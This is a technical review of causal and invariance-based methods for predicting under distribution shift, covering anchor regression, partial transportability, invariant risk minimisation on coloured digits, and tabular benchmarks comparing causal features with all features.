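Kostin and colleagues show that anchor regression comes close to the best possible guarantee when the unseen shift is very small, but generally not when it is large. If all of the shift is in unseen directions, anchor regression's worst-case error grows at the same rate as that of least squares, so collecting data from several environments does not slow that growth.

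A simulation with 15 predictors, which the training environments shift in six directions, supports this. When test shifts are confined to those six directions, the errors of anchor regression and the new method, which minimises the worst-case robust risk, level off, while the error of least squares keeps rising. When two unseen directions are added, all three errors rise linearly, but the new method's error rises much more slowly than the other two and stays close to the theoretical minimum. The simulation used the least favourable causal coefficients that fit the training data, so it tests the formula but provides little evidence about typical data.

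### The gene experiment

The real data come from an experiment that suppressed one gene at a time in human cells and measured the activity of 622 genes in each of 162,751 cells. Kostin and colleagues call the interventions knockouts, although the technique, CRISPR interference, lowers a gene's activity without deleting the gene.

The analysis used 28 genes that are always active in untreated cells, with each in turn as the outcome. The predictors were the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each training set consisted of the 10,691 untreated cells and 20 cells in which the experimenters had suppressed one of the three predictors. Three choices of suppressed predictor for each of 28 outcomes gave 84 training sets.

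The test sets combined new cells with the same gene suppressed as in training and cells with one of the other two predictors suppressed. The second group made up 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent of the test set. To vary the strength of the shift, Kostin and colleagues kept between 10 and 90 per cent of the suppressed cells, starting with those in which the suppressed gene's expression was closest to its average in untreated cells.

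The experiment compared five methods: least squares, invariant causal prediction at the 5 per cent level, anchor regression and DRIG with $\gamma = 50$, and the new method with $\gamma = 50$ and $C_{\text{ker}} = 1$. When the test set contained no unseen knockouts, anchor regression and DRIG did best. When the share of unseen knockouts was 33 per cent, they already did worse than least squares. The new method did better than both, and its lead grew with that share. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the older invariance-based methods rose considerably.

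The sizes of these differences are harder to state because Kostin and colleagues plot the results as curves, with no table of values, and did not release code with the conference paper. The axis is marked from 0.1 to 0.5 in mean squared error, so the gaps between methods are a few tenths at most.

Every point on the curves is an average over the 84 training sets, whereas the theorem is about the worst case. A value of $\gamma$ smaller than 50 would have brought anchor regression closer to pooled least squares, which would have narrowed its deficit on unseen knockouts but made it somewhat worse on seen ones. The new method's settings are strict enough that it probably gave almost no weight to the unseen directions, which would explain why stronger shifts hardly affected it. The data also depart from the model, because suppressing a gene overrides its normal regulation rather than just adding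 an independent shift.

Even so, the result is a useful contrast to the gene experiment of Shen and colleagues, in which DRIG beat least squares after training on interventions on every measured gene. Here the training data included interventions on only one of three predictors, and DRIG lost its advantage once the other two shifted.

### Interventions the bound leaves out

All of this concerns interventions on $X$ that are missing from training. The model of Kostin and colleagues does not allow interventions on $Y$ or $H$, in training or afterwards, because their analysis depends on knowing which part of $b^*$ is identifiable. Likewise, the test sets in the gene experiment contain no cells in which the experimenters suppressed the outcome gene.

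Adding these interventions to the fluid example weakens the guarantee. An independent shift in lactate again adds its full mean square to the error, whatever the weights on dose and fluid. If a shift in severity adds amounts of equal size to the equations for fluid and lactate, with the same sign or opposite signs, the error grows by $\gamma'(b_2^* - b_2 \pm 1)^2$. For a rule that ignores fluid, the worst-case slope rises from 3 to $(\sqrt3 + 1)^2 \approx 7.46$.

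The lower bound still holds in these cases, because allowing more kinds of shift cannot lower the worst case. But the actual worst case may be far above the bound, and the rule that attains the bound may no longer be the best one.

### Partial transportability

A related approach can include changes to the outcome. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, start from a selection diagram, a causal graph with extra arrows pointing at each variable whose mechanism (its equation or noise distribution) may differ between a training environment and the new one. Variables without such an arrow are assumed to have the same mechanism in both. The worst-case error of a classifier is its largest error over all structural causal models that fit both the training data and the diagram.

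For categorical variables this is a finite optimisation problem. For example, only four functions map a binary cause to a binary effect, so any such mechanism amounts to a random choice among the four. The unknowns are the probabilities of these choices, which must reproduce the training data and be the same in environments that share a mechanism. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent each mechanism by a neural network and search for the worst case by gradient ascent.

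One of the simulated examples has ten binary causes. $Y$ is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, except that a hidden variable flips $Y$ 20 per cent of the time. A measurement $W$ records the hidden variable almost perfectly in both training environments but is no better than chance in the new one. Another measurement, $Z$, is an effect that copies $Y$ 90 per cent of the time and copies $W$ otherwise. Three classifiers had the following error rates.

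| Classifier uses | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The table shows only one of the new environments the diagram allows. In the worst one the search found, the first classifier was wrong 90 per cent of the time. The classifier that uses $Z$ had the lowest worst-case error, at 5 per cent.

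Both figures are too low, because gradient ascent can stop short of the maximum. If $W$ is almost always the opposite of the hidden variable, which the diagram permits, the first classifier is wrong nearly every time. If the ten causes are also nearly always 0, $Z$ is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The effect of $Y$ still predicts better than the direct causes, but a safety guarantee needs a true upper limit, which an incomplete search does not give.

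The diagram can also have an arrow pointing at $Y$, which means that $Y$'s mechanism may differ between environments. Jalaldoust and colleagues give a small example in which one training environment shares $Y$'s mechanism with the new environment and the other does not. Data from the first environment then limit how $Y$ can behave in the new one. If $Y$'s new mechanism may differ from its mechanism in every training environment, no such limit exists. A classifier that uses only direct causes of $Y$ then has a worst-case error of essentially 100 per cent, since the new mechanism could produce the opposite of each prediction. A classifier based on an effect of $Y$ can still have a guarantee on its error, as long as the effect's mechanism stays the same and depends on nothing else that changes.

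Both approaches consider every model that fits the training data. Kostin and colleagues need no causal graph, but they assume linear equations and limits on the size of the shifts and of the causal coefficients. Jalaldoust and colleagues allow any functions and shifts of any size but require the graph, so a hospital analyst would have to say which mechanisms differ at a hospital that has supplied no data. Leaving out an arrow could invalidate the guarantee.

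### Doses outside the training range

Jalaldoust and colleagues also assume that every combination of values has a positive probability in every environment, so a new environment never contains a value that was impossible in training. But continuous predictors, such as doses, can fall outside the training range. This does no harm in a linear model, because the slope over any range of doses applies everywhere. It is a serious problem for nonlinear models, even in directions that the training environments shifted.

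*A causal framework for distribution generalization* gives a criterion for when the training data are sufficient. One prediction function must come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible worst-case error in every model that fits the training distribution. The fluid example does not meet this criterion because, at $\gamma' = 9$, the best weight on fluid is 1.61 if the true effect is $\sqrt3$ and $-1.51$ if it is $-\sqrt3$, and no single weight is close to both.

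The same work shows that strong assumptions about the form of the function are necessary whenever interventions take $X$ outside its training range. Suppose all the training hospitals give doses between 0 and 1, and lactate rises by 2 per unit of dose. Above a dose of 1, lactate might keep rising at the same rate or level off. At a dose of 3, these two models predict lactate levels of 6 and 2. The prediction with the smallest worst-case error is 4, which adds a squared error of 4 under either model. If the function may do anything outside the training range, the worst-case error has no limit.

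It is enough to assume that the causal function is smooth and continues as a straight line beyond the training range, provided that the function is identifiable within that range. A method called NILE uses this assumption. It estimates the function by nonlinear instrumental-variables regression and extends it linearly, and the estimate converges to the causal function as the amount of data grows. The training data cannot show whether the assumption holds at higher doses, so support for it has to come from pharmacology or from a hospital that has used those doses. The convergence guarantee also covers only interventions on the predictors and on outside variables that influence them, so it would not apply to a hospital where lactate itself responds differently to the drug.

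## Invariant risk minimisation and the coloured digits

The methods so far start from meaningful variables, such as a dose or the activity of a gene. An image classifier starts from pixels, and it makes little sense to ask which pixels are direct causes of the label. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed learning suitable features from the raw input instead of selecting variables.

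### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns a function $\Phi$ that turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ that turns the features into a prediction. The same $w$ has to be the best possible classifier on those features in every training environment. With $R^e$ for the average error in environment $e$, IRM looks for the pair $(\Phi, w)$ with the lowest total error $\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)$ among the pairs that meet the constraint

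$$R^e(w\circ\Phi)\le R^e(v\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for every training environment } e \text{ and every other classifier } v.$$

For squared error and the usual classification loss, the constraint means that the expected outcome given the features, $E[Y\mid\Phi(X)]$, is the same in every environment. Invariant causal prediction compares more than the expected value, so in the chain from dose to lactate to blood marker, it rejected every set of predictors because lactate was noisier in hospital B. IRM accepts the dose because its slope is 1 in both hospitals. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise variance of $Y$ to change within a finite range. They exclude changes in the expected value of $Y$ given its direct causes, since arbitrary changes to $Y$'s equation would make prediction impossible.

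A hidden confounder is a problem even if nothing intervenes on it. In the model with causal slope 2, the least-squares slope is 2.5 in the original hospital and 2.05 in a second hospital, where a shift of mean square 9 is added to the doses. No nonzero slope is optimal in both, so the only linear rule that satisfies the constraint predicts average lactate for every patient. Its error is 7 in the first hospital and 43 in the second, while the causal slope's error is 1 in both. Arjovsky and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem for linear models by assuming that the noise in $Y$ is independent of the invariant features.

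The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate minimisation in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, treats $\Phi$ as the whole predictor and multiplies its output by a dummy number $w$ fixed at 1:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The derivative is zero when rescaling the predictions would not reduce the error in that environment. At $\lambda=0$ the method is pooled training, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on invariance. Because the penalty is soft, the solution may be only approximately invariant. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, some of which included a hidden confounder, IRMv1 estimated the causal coefficients more accurately than pooled training or invariant causal prediction.

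### The coloured digits

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues prepared each image in three steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25 per cent. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. Colour the image red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colour with probability 20 per cent in one training environment, 10 per cent in the other and 90 per cent in the test environment.

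Shape therefore predicts the label with 75 per cent accuracy everywhere. Colour predicts it with 80 or 90 per cent accuracy in training and 10 per cent in the test. The published accuracies were as follows.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible shape classifier | 75% | 75% |

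IRMv1's accuracy came within about six points of that of a model given no colour information. But the comparison favoured IRMv1, because Arjovsky and colleagues had used accuracy in the test environment to choose its settings, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings at random and trained with squared error, IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than pooled training. But when they chose among the runs by the training objective, the selected model did worse in the test environment than predicting zero for every image.

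### Changing the labels instead of the colours

Suppose that deployment changes step 2 but not step 3. The flip rate rises from 25 to 40 per cent, and colours still follow the final label with a 15 per cent error, the average of the two training environments' error rates. The accuracies below are for ideal classifiers that each use only one feature.

| Environment | Label flips | Colour errors | Shape classifier | Colour classifier |
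|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training average | 25% | 15% | 75% | 85% |
| Colour link reversed | 25% | 90% | 75% | 10% |
| Noisier labels | 40% | 15% | 60% | 85% |

With the colour link reversed, the distribution of the label given the shape is stable, and the distribution of the colour given the label changes. With noisier labels it is the other way round. The colour classifier keeps its accuracy because the colour still depends on the final label in the same way and the two labels remain about equally common. (A stable distribution of the predictors given the label can also serve as a basis for adapting a model.)

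IRM's theory allows an intervention to make $Y$ noisier if the expected value of $Y$ stays the same. A numerical outcome can meet this condition, but the expected value of a 0–1 label is the probability of a 1. For the digits 5 to 9, making the labels noisier lowers that probability from 0.75 to 0.60, so the theory excludes this intervention on $Y$.

How much this matters depends on what the label represents. If the flips are annotators' mistakes and the user wants to know the digit, the shape classifier is still perfect, and colour agrees with the digit's true class only 57 per cent of the time. If the flips are part of the outcome, as when two patients with the same scan have different biopsy results, the shape classifier now predicts the outcome less accurately.

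The training data do not determine which version will occur in deployment. A training method given the same two environments returns the same classifier in both cases, so it cannot use shape for one and colour for the other. The colour link varied between the training environments and the label noise did not, which is a reason to prefer shape if future changes resemble past ones. Shape also has the better worst case, 60 per cent against 10 for colour. But an analyst who knows that the annotators are about to change, and that the colouring is not, should prefer colour.

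IRM keeps whatever relation was constant across the training environments. If those environments had had label flips of 25 and 40 per cent and a constant colour error of 15 per cent, IRM would have selected colour. If both rates had varied, then barring exact cancellations, IRM could only have made the same prediction for every image, with about 50 per cent accuracy.

Kamath and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, almost any two environments are enough to reveal which relations are invariant across a whole family of environments. Inputs and labels must take finitely many values, and the probabilities in each environment must be analytic functions (given locally by power series) of parameters that range over a connected open set. Continuity alone is not enough. For the coloured digits, the parameters are the label-flip rate and the colour-error rate. Two environments picked at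 random would differ in both, and unlimited data would show that neither the digit nor the colour has an invariant relation to the label. The original training environments are among the exceptions that the theorem allows, because both have a flip rate of exactly 25 per cent.

### Too few environments, and features that are not linear

IRM can also fail when nothing intervenes on the label. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) assume unlimited data from each of $E$ environments. The label $y=\pm1$ has the same probabilities in every environment. Given the label, the invariant features are normal with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every environment, and the $d_e$ environmental features are normal with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. The model's input is a one-to-one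 function of all these features.

If that function is linear and so is $\Phi$, the result depends on whether the number of environments, $E$, exceeds the dimension of the environmental features, $d_e$. When $E>d_e$, under mild conditions that rule out coincidences, every nontrivial solution that satisfies IRM's constraint uses no environmental features. When $E\le d_e$ and the environments' mean vectors are linearly independent, some solution satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features and has a strictly lower training error than the best invariant predictor, so IRM's objective wrongly ranks it above that predictor.

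An example with two environmental features of variance 1 shows why. In environment A their means are $2y$ and 0, and in environment B they are $y$ and $y$. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum has mean $2y$ and variance 2 in both environments. The best classifier on the sum is the same in both, so the sum appears invariant. In a new environment with means $-2y$ and 0, that classifier usually predicts the wrong label. A third training environment with means 0 and $y$ would have shown that the sum is not invariant, because its mean there is $y$.

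A predictor that uses only environmental features can do better in training than the best invariant predictor. Let $\tilde\mu$ measure the strength of the combination that looks invariant ($\sqrt2$ in the example). Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the environmental predictor does better in every environment that meets two conditions. The combination must separate the labels better than the invariant features do, which means $\sigma_e\tilde\mu>\lVert\mu_c\rVert/\sigma_c$. The labels must also not be too unbalanced, which means $2\sigma_e\tilde\mu\,\lVert\mu_c\rVert/\sigma_c\ge|\log(\eta/(1-\eta))|$, where $\eta$ is the probability of $y=1$.

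By this count, the coloured digits are a favourable case, with one shortcut and two environments, but realistic images may have many more shortcuts than environments. The original theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues is stricter still. It requires more than $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ the rank of the linear map $\Phi$. For the 392 input values of a coloured digit and a map of rank 10, that is 422 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic, since two environments were enough in their experiments, and say they could not prove a counterpart for nonlinear features.

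For nonlinear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the best invariant predictor near the training data and like one trained on the pooled data everywhere else, which is close to the opposite of what one would want. In the simplified version of the theorem, with $\sigma_e^2=1$ and any constant $\epsilon>1$, the construction has two parts.

- On the training data, the predictor differs from the best invariant one on at most a fraction $p=\exp\{-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\}$ of cases, and its invariance penalty shrinks in proportion to $p^2$, apart from a factor that grows with $d_e$ and the size of the means.
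- In a new environment whose mean is at least $(\sqrt\epsilon+\delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ away from every training mean and its mirror image, for some $\delta>0$, the predictor agrees with pooled training on all but a fraction $q=\frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}e^{-\delta^2}$ of cases.

With 100 environmental features and $\epsilon=2$, $p$ is about four in a million, so the difference would not show up in any realistic sample. The error rate exceeds $0.975-q$ if the new environment also reverses the link between the environmental features and the label strongly enough, and if the pooled classifier used those features reasonably well in every training environment.

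This existence result shows that a low value of the objective does not guarantee invariance far from the training data, but it does not show that ordinary training finds such a contrived predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several successors of IRM, including one that penalises differences in error between environments.

### A penalty that admits the wrong predictors

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that occurs even with only two features and unlimited data. They code shape, colour and label as $+1$ or $-1$. Shape differs from the label with the same probability $\alpha$ in every environment, while colour differs from it with a probability $\beta$ that varies between environments. With $\alpha=0.25$ and training values of 0.1 and 0.2 for $\beta$, as in the coloured digits, both IRM and its linear form find the shape rule. IRMv1 approaches the linear form as $\lambda$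 grows.

The linear form fails when $\alpha=0.1$ and the training values are 0.2 and 0.25. The second and third columns below give the strength of each rule's prediction in the direction of the shape, and the other columns give half the mean squared error.

| Rule | Colour agrees with shape | Colour disagrees | Loss at $\beta=0.2$ | Loss at $\beta=0.25$ | Loss at $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
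| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, any classifier | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, linear form | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear form relies on colour more than pooled training does, and has a higher loss when the colour link reverses. This happens because the penalty only measures whether rescaling all the predictions together would lower the loss. At $\beta=0.2$, the rule predicts 0.956 when the features agree and 0.294 when they disagree, while the true averages are 0.946 and 0.385. The two errors cancel in the derivative, so the penalty is zero.

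More environments of the same kind would not help, because the derivative is linear in $\beta$, so a rule that passes at two values of $\beta$ passes at all of them. The linear form picks the shape rule only if the average $\beta$ in training lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. But all three rules follow the shape, so each is 90 per cent accurate in every environment, and the error is in their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on digit images with these rates, IRMv1 and pooled training had about the same test loss.

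Full IRM, with unrestricted classifiers, can also select a poor predictor. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two invariant predictors. One always has a loss of 0.47. The other has a loss of $0.47+0.09\theta$, where the parameter $\theta$ lies between $-1/6$ and $1/3$ and controls how often the predictor's feature is zero and therefore useless. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second predictor, whose loss approaches 0.5 as $\theta$ approaches $1/3$, no better than predicting zero. No test of invariance given the feature can detect this problem, because the distribution of the label given the feature stays the same while the feature becomes informative less often.

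With finite samples, chance differences between datasets can also leave no exactly invariant predictor. When Kamath and colleagues changed the flip rates by at most 0.005 in an example with three environments, the linear form switched from the shape rule to predicting zero. IRMv1 tolerates such differences at a moderate $\lambda$ but abruptly switches to predicting zero as $\lambda$ grows, and there was no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

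### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on IRM is divided. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and overfits to shortcuts when there are few environments. It proposes also applying the penalty to artificially extrapolated distributions. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that IRM recovers the causal features if the training environments span the distributions that interventions can produce. This claim depends mostly on that condition, and Rosenfeld and colleagues had already argued that pooled training should do just as well when the training environments cover the possibilities.

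The most favourable evidence comes from text. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, compared IRMv1 with pooled training on book reviews, news articles and film plots. They created shortcuts by letting the label produce a telltale word, by letting a hidden confounder produce it, or by biasing the sampling. The shortcut's strength differed between two training environments, and its direction reversed in the test data. On the test data, IRMv1 was more accurate than pooled training in all nine combinations of text collection and shortcut type, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it was less accurate by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

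Grunenwald and colleagues also used 397,000 real biographies, in which gender is associated with profession. For ten pairs of professions, they resampled the data so that this association varied during training and reversed in the test. Average accuracy rose from 43 to 79 per cent, but for attorneys and paralegals it rose only from 8 to 47 per cent, still below chance. The benefit was much smaller when the shortcut was an actor's name inserted into film reviews. A moderate penalty raised test accuracy from 73.9 to 74.5 per cent. A penalty ten times as strong lowered it to 70.4 per cent but made the model much less sensitive to misleading names.

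These results show that IRMv1 can work on more than coloured digits when the environments expose the shortcut. They are more limited as evidence about real deployment, because Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model and built the environments themselves. They also did not test a label whose mechanism changes after training. In the experiments with a hidden confounder, the confounder's effect on the label stayed the same, and only the accuracy with which the inserted word reflected the confounder changed. IRMv1 held up well when they raised the label noise, but the noise was the same in both training environments.

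A successor called EQRM (empirical quantile risk minimisation) minimises a chosen quantile of the error across environments instead of the average. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), as the quantile level approaches 1, EQRM converges to the best predictor among those with the same error in every environment, provided that one exists with finite training error. Under further conditions, it recovers the causal predictor. In the original coloured digits, the shape classifier has an error of 25 per cent in every environment. In an environment with noisier labels, its error is 40 per cent, so it no longer has the equal error across environments that justified choosing it.

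*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) comes closer to the label-intervention problem. In one version of its coloured digits, colour directly affects the label and the effect changes with the environment, so a model that discards colour loses useful information. The paper's method, NGMM, came closest to the best achievable accuracy in every setting, including environments where the effect changed sign. This result is a good reason to model a changing mechanism instead of looking only for what stays constant.

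Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, defends the principle behind IRM seven years after co-writing the original paper, but concedes there was limited evidence that IRM worked better than pooled training. The defence is that a single label per example gives too little information about how a model reached its answer, and that the optimisation problem is hard. Language models write out their reasoning, which may reveal a shortcut that a label alone would hide. Lopez-Paz therefore suggests asking a model the same question from several perspectives, such as those of three medical specialists, and keeping only what the answers have in common. If they have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. The paper includes no experiments on this proposal, and Lopez-Paz acknowledges that the method cannot expose an error shared by the model's whole training corpus.

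Lopez-Paz argues that having enough data would not make invariance unnecessary, because the world keeps producing new environments. Analysts do not know in advance which environments should count, and in this account they have to revise the list as they learn more. For models that keep learning after deployment, Lopez-Paz advises against using periods of time as environments, because a search for invariance would then discard new patterns. A lasting change in how the label comes about is one of those patterns.

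## Tabular benchmarks: causal features against all features

The columns of a table, unlike the pixels of an image, usually have known meanings, so an analyst can use existing research to identify which columns are causes of the outcome and train an ordinary model on those alone. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) did this for 16 tasks. In every task, models trained on all the columns predicted at least as well as models trained on only the causal columns, up to statistical error, both on data like the training data and in new environments.

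### Sorting features by cause

Each task is a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a person has diabetes or whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) describe in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government guidance and a medical practitioner, and sorted the features of each task into nested sets:

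- A feature is causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences it.
- The arguably causal set adds features that influence the outcome but may also be influenced by it, and features whose influence is plausible but uncertain.
- The full set contains everything in the table.

For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis prompts people to change their habits and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, meaning that diabetes causes them.

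The table lists six of the tasks. The last column shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Gardner and colleagues moved a well-tuned boosted decision tree model from the training environments to the new one.

| Task | Environments differ in | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Region | 23 | 15 | 4 | −1.3 |
| Hypertension | Body mass index | 18 | 14 | 5 | −4.4 |
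| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 | −4.5 |
| Death in hospital | Insurance type | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | −6.3 |
| Public health insurance | Disability | 19 | 16 | 8 | −14.5 |
| Next answer correct (ASSISTments) | School | 15 | 13 | 9 | −34.5 |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees, neural networks and several methods designed for robustness. They chose the settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The main results come from about 42,000 models.

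### What the comparison found

The arguably causal set also did at least as well as the causal set in all 16 tasks. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less in the new environment with all features than with the causal set. All features and the arguably causal set usually performed similarly, and in 15 tasks their drops in accuracy were indistinguishable.

In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the more common label for everybody. The accuracy of such a model equals the share of that label, so its fall in a new environment measures only label shift. Death in hospital was the only task where accuracy fell clearly less with causal features than with all features, and this was because the causal model did little more than predict the more common label.

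The gap between a constant guess and the best model also varies by task. In the published plots, the gap in the new environment is at most about one percentage point for diabetes and unemployment, and about 20 points for income.

More surprisingly, adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had them. On their own, anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. One possible reason is that most people do not have the condition being predicted. People with high blood pressure are more likely to have diabetes, but their probability of having it is seldom above 50%, so high blood pressure alone doesn't change the predicted label, though it can when combined with age or obesity.

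Because the sorting of features might contain mistakes, Nastl and Hardt removed the causal features one at a time and also tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost no subset beat the full set of causal features. The exception was ASSISTments, where several subsets did better, all of them without the feature that records which skill a question tests. That feature is among the clearest causes of a correct answer in the study, and Nastl and Hardt do not explain the result. If schools teach the skills to different standards, the effect of the skill on the answer would differ between schools, which is an intervention on $Y$.

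Eight tasks had enough training environments for invariant risk minimisation and related methods, but none of these methods improved on an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers a causal graph from conditional independences, returned causes in four of 14. In the unemployment task, it classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although this is more plausibly a result.

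Later work suggests that part of the difficulty lies in finding the right features. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (2026) studies a different feature set, the Markov boundary, which is the smallest set of variables that makes all the others irrelevant for predicting $Y$. In a causal graph without hidden variables, it normally consists of $Y$'s direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. On data from six families of structural causal models, models restricted to the true boundary often predicted substantially better than models given all features, and the gain grew as the number of features rose and the share of relevant ones fell. Models restricted to boundaries that discovery algorithms estimated from the data rarely did better than models given all features, and the algorithms ran out of computing time before they reached the cases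 where the potential gain was largest.

According to the study, part of the failure arises because missing a relevant feature hurts prediction more than including an irrelevant one. A model can learn to give a useless column little weight, but it cannot recover the information in a deleted column. The same reasoning counts against a conservative list of causes, which may omit relevant features. The boundary's success doesn't support using causes alone either, because the boundary includes effects of $Y$.

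### Which shifts the benchmarks contain

Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, though they do not think their results contradict the theory itself. They put the burden of proof on those who recommend causal methods. They explain why by comparison with social science, where smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but much less so in California. In a structural causal model, the equation for $Y$ differs between the two states, and no choice of predictors can protect a prediction rule from that difference.

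Earlier studies of tabular data had found such changes. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that concept shift was the most common kind of shift in the datasets it examined. Gardner and colleagues trained 19 kinds of model on TableShift's 15 tasks and found that performance was closely linked to label shift instead. Accuracy in the training environments and the change in the label distribution together explained 99 per cent of the variance in accuracy in the new environments.

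These findings are compatible, since a label shift is normally also a concept shift. Gardner and colleagues expect almost every real shift to mix changes in the labels, the features and the relation between them. Methods built to withstand label shift did not remove the link in their study, so the change in the label distribution may be a symptom of other changes. They included only datasets on which a well-tuned model lost a significant amount of accuracy, so the benchmark cannot be used to estimate how often shifts reduce accuracy in general.

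TableShift's data splits create a further problem for the causal predictor. Many of its environments are groups of people who differ in a probable cause of the outcome, such as body mass index for hypertension or education for unemployment. If the analyst leaves that cause out of the model, the environment acts directly on $Y$, and the guarantee for causal predictors doesn't apply. If the analyst includes it, the model has to extrapolate, because the new environment contains only values of that cause that never occurred in training, and boosted trees extrapolate badly.

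Nastl and Hardt argue that using all features might still do best because, if all environments are positive reweightings of one another, the most accurate classifier in one is also the most accurate in every other. This is true when the weights depend only on the features (pure covariate shift), but not when they also depend on the label. In the coloured digits, every combination of shape, colour and label occurs in both training and test, so the two environments are positive reweightings of each other, yet their best classifiers differ.

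A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Accuracy depends only on which label a model gives the higher probability. If a person's probability of having health insurance falls from 0.9 to 0.7 between environments, the relation has changed considerably, but the best prediction is still "insured". A classifier can therefore withstand much concept shift that would immediately increase the squared errors in the earlier linear examples.

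### Hidden confounders as the explanation

Reddy and colleagues attribute the whole pattern to hidden confounders whose distributions differ between environments. On this account, the relation between the causal features and the outcome isn't stable across environments, and adding other features helps because they carry information about the confounders. The study used eight of the TableShift tasks and the feature sets of Nastl and Hardt. Average accuracies in the new environments, in per cent, were as follows.

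| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Neural network, pooled training | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

Risk extrapolation penalises differences in error between environments. For boosted trees, nearly all of the gain comes from moving from causal to arguably causal features, and the remaining columns add 0.28 points. Three of the five methods did slightly worse with all features than with the arguably causal ones.

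The low scores for invariant risk minimisation are weak evidence against invariance, because they are averages over five random choices of settings per method, with no tuning. Reddy and colleagues also tuned three of the methods on five datasets, where invariant risk minimisation reached 65.48 per cent in the new environments and pooled training of a neural network reached 80.89. But on three of those datasets, the accuracy of invariant risk minimisation was identical to two decimal places across random starts, as it would be if the model gave everybody the same label. On diabetes, its accuracy averaged about 43 per cent with a standard deviation of 32 points. The method seems to have failed to train, perhaps because its penalty was too strong, and a failed run is weak evidence about whether an invariant relation exists.

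To show that confounders shift in these data, Reddy and colleagues estimate how much the environment affects the features, the label, the features given the label, and the label given the features. All four estimates are above zero in every dataset. A shifting confounder would produce this result, but so would separate interventions on $X$ and $Y$.

Suppose low income is the only systematic influence on whether a household receives food stamps. In state A, half the households have low incomes, and 60 per cent of those receive food stamps, compared with 20 per cent of the others. In state B, 80 per cent have low incomes, and more generous rules raise the two rates to 80 and 40 per cent. The share of households receiving food stamps rises from 40 per cent in A to 72 per cent in B, and the share of recipients who have low incomes rises from 75 to 89 per cent. The distributions of income and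 food stamp receipt, and of each given the other, therefore all differ between the states, although there is no confounder. A change in eligibility rules is an intervention on $Y$. Reddy and colleagues use a similar example, in which states differ in these rules.

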